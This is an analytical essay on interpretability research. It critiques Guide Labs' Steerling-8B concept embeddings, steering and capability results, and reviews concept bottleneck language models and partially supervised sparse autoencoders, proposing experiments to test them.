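Guide Labs interprets an unlabeled concept by looking at which output tokens its embedding promotes most. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists 50 examples. One promotes British spellings such as "favour" and "analyse", another promotes words for "you" in several languages, and a third promotes the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file. Digits and spelled-out numbers have separate concepts.

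Most of the 50 concepts concern grammar, punctuation or formatting, whereas the labels mostly describe topics. This is consistent with the unlabeled part encoding what the labels omit, as Cheung and colleagues' free units encoded identity when the labels covered expression. But any good language model has to represent grammar, and there is no version of Steerling-8B trained without labels to compare it with. The post compares its concepts with random directions in three other models, a very easy baseline to beat.

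The list also suggests considerable duplication. Six of the 50 concepts have "However" among their top tokens, under names such as "Formal Discourse Transitions", "Conversational Discourse Markers" and "Emotional Discourse Starters". These concepts may usefully distinguish kinds of writing, or the model may have spread one feature over several of them. Some other concepts are mixtures, such as one that combines negations like "isn" and "wasn" with "affordable", "supermarket" and "delicious".

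Guide Labs also scored how strongly and coherently each concept promotes related tokens. Labeled concepts mostly scored 0.35–0.45 and unlabeled ones 0.20–0.30, though the two distributions overlap substantially. An automated judge rated both groups about equally specific. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the groups occupy neighboring but distinct regions. The company takes this as confirmation that they differ in structure, but the 256-dimensional restriction could produce the separation by itself.

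### Steering with labeled concepts

Each labeled concept has its own embedding, so adding that embedding to the hidden states should make the model write about the concept. This worked only partly after pretraining, as roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added their embeddings. Guide Labs says this happened because training had never included such additions.

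The second training stage therefore included short phases with labels for individual tokens. The model learned to activate an added concept and to favor words associated with it. An automated judge scored 72 random concepts from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the pretrained model | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering the pretrained model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
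| Steering the final model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the text was considerably worse. Labeling a dimension near the output was therefore not enough to make interventions at earlier layers work reliably.

Suppressing a concept caused a problem similar to the one with red and cyan in the anchored autoencoder. Subtracting a publishing concept from the token scores made words such as "Publisher" less likely, but it also made unrelated tokens at the opposite end of the direction, such as "problem" and "breakpoints", more likely. The researchers solved this by subtracting the concept only from tokens that it promotes.

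### The cost in capability

Guide Labs describes the increase in loss from making a model interpretable as a small, fixed offset. In its fits for next-token models, however, ten times more compute reduces the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For diffusion models, the figures are 11% and 15%. The company attributes the steeper improvement to the smallest models, in which the concepts take up most of the parameters, compared with only 4% at 8 billion parameters. This explanation is more plausible than a literal reading of the fits, which would mean that models with concepts eventually overtake the others.

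These fits suggest that concepts don't hurt performance more as models scale up, but the models with and without concepts overlap only over a tenfold range of compute. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small models with concepts. Its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the better of two extrapolations predicted. The company didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts on the same data, so the effect of concepts on performance at that size is unknown.

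On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six older open models of similar size ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. They were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and on different data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts. The 2025 post has a better comparison, in which three sizes of each kind of model were trained with and without concepts. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was almost the same, although the models with concepts used an earlier version of the design.

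### Why Steerling-8B is a weak test of a few labels

Steerling-8B has 33,732 labeled concepts in a 4,096-dimensional space, or about eight per dimension. By the rotation argument, 4,096 independent labeled directions would be enough to fix every axis, so Steerling-8B can't show whether a few labels leave the rest undetermined. The multi-task results also suggest that this many labels, unlike a few, could make unlabeled features readable.

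Guide Labs argues that its fixed list of concepts reduces ambiguity between training runs. This is true of the names of the labeled concepts, but nothing similarly fixes the 101,196 unlabeled ones. One could test whether the claim also holds for them by training two models from different seeds and comparing their unlabeled concepts.

The most informative missing experiment would train otherwise identical models with different numbers of labels, for example 0, 10, 1,000 and 33,732. Another would remove the independence loss. Both seem feasible at the scale of the company's other tests. They would show whether the clean-looking unlabeled concepts depend on the labels, on the loss, or just on having a large set of embeddings near the output.

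### Hiding a few concepts from the unlabeled part

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supervising only a few concepts. For news articles, the concepts are world, sport, business and technology. The text generator has a layer of labeled concept units beside an unsupervised layer.

Training is adversarial. A classifier learns to predict the category from the unsupervised layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uncertain. With four categories, the classifier would ideally assign each a probability of 25%.

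This targets copies more directly than Steerling-8B's covariance penalty, but it protects only against copies the classifier can detect. In image models, Jha and colleagues used new classifiers to find copies that adversarial training had missed. In language, hiding a concept may also conflict with writing fluently. A report that mentions a goalkeeper is almost certainly about sport, so an unsupervised layer that hid the category would also have to lose information about the words. Removing height cleanly conflicted with keeping a faithful dimension for foot length in much the same way.

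### Sparse autoencoders with one supervised latent

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations of a trained language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *SCAR* (2024), Härle, Friedrich and colleagues used labels to tie one latent of such an autoencoder to a concept such as toxicity, while the other latents learned from reconstruction and sparsity as usual. The language model is frozen, so the labels can change only how the autoencoder represents its activations.

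*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) reports that guided autoencoders isolate labeled concepts better than ordinary autoencoders and allow steering with less damage to the generated text. *AlignSAE* (2025) first trains without labels, then ties chosen latents to listed concepts and leaves the others for reconstruction. These results mainly concern the supervised latents and provide much less information about how the unsupervised ones change.

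There is reason to expect some unsupervised latents to duplicate what a supervised latent encodes. An ordinary sparse autoencoder may split toxicity into insults, threats and slurs. Adding a supervised latent for toxicity in general wouldn't make those narrower latents useless, because they still help to reconstruct the differences between an insult and a threat. If they remained, deleting the supervised latent would leave much of the concept in place.

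The type of sparsity also affects whether an unsupervised latent copies the supervised one. Suppose an activation needs 3 units along the toxicity direction. The supervised latent can supply all 3, or it can supply 2 while an identical unsupervised latent supplies 1. The activations sum to 3 either way, so a penalty on their sum doesn't discourage the copy. A limit on the number of active latents does, because the copy takes a slot that another feature could have used.

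As Guide Labs points out in criticizing the method, sparse autoencoders trained without labels learn different sets of features from different random seeds, which makes them a convenient test for partial supervision. Researchers could train several autoencoders on the same activations, with and without one labeled latent, and match the unsupervised latents across seeds. If the label made the related latents more consistent, that would be evidence that it also shapes the unsupervised latents. Comparing reconstruction error at the same sparsity would show how much the label worsened reconstruction, and a probe on the unsupervised latents would show how much information about the concept they still contained.
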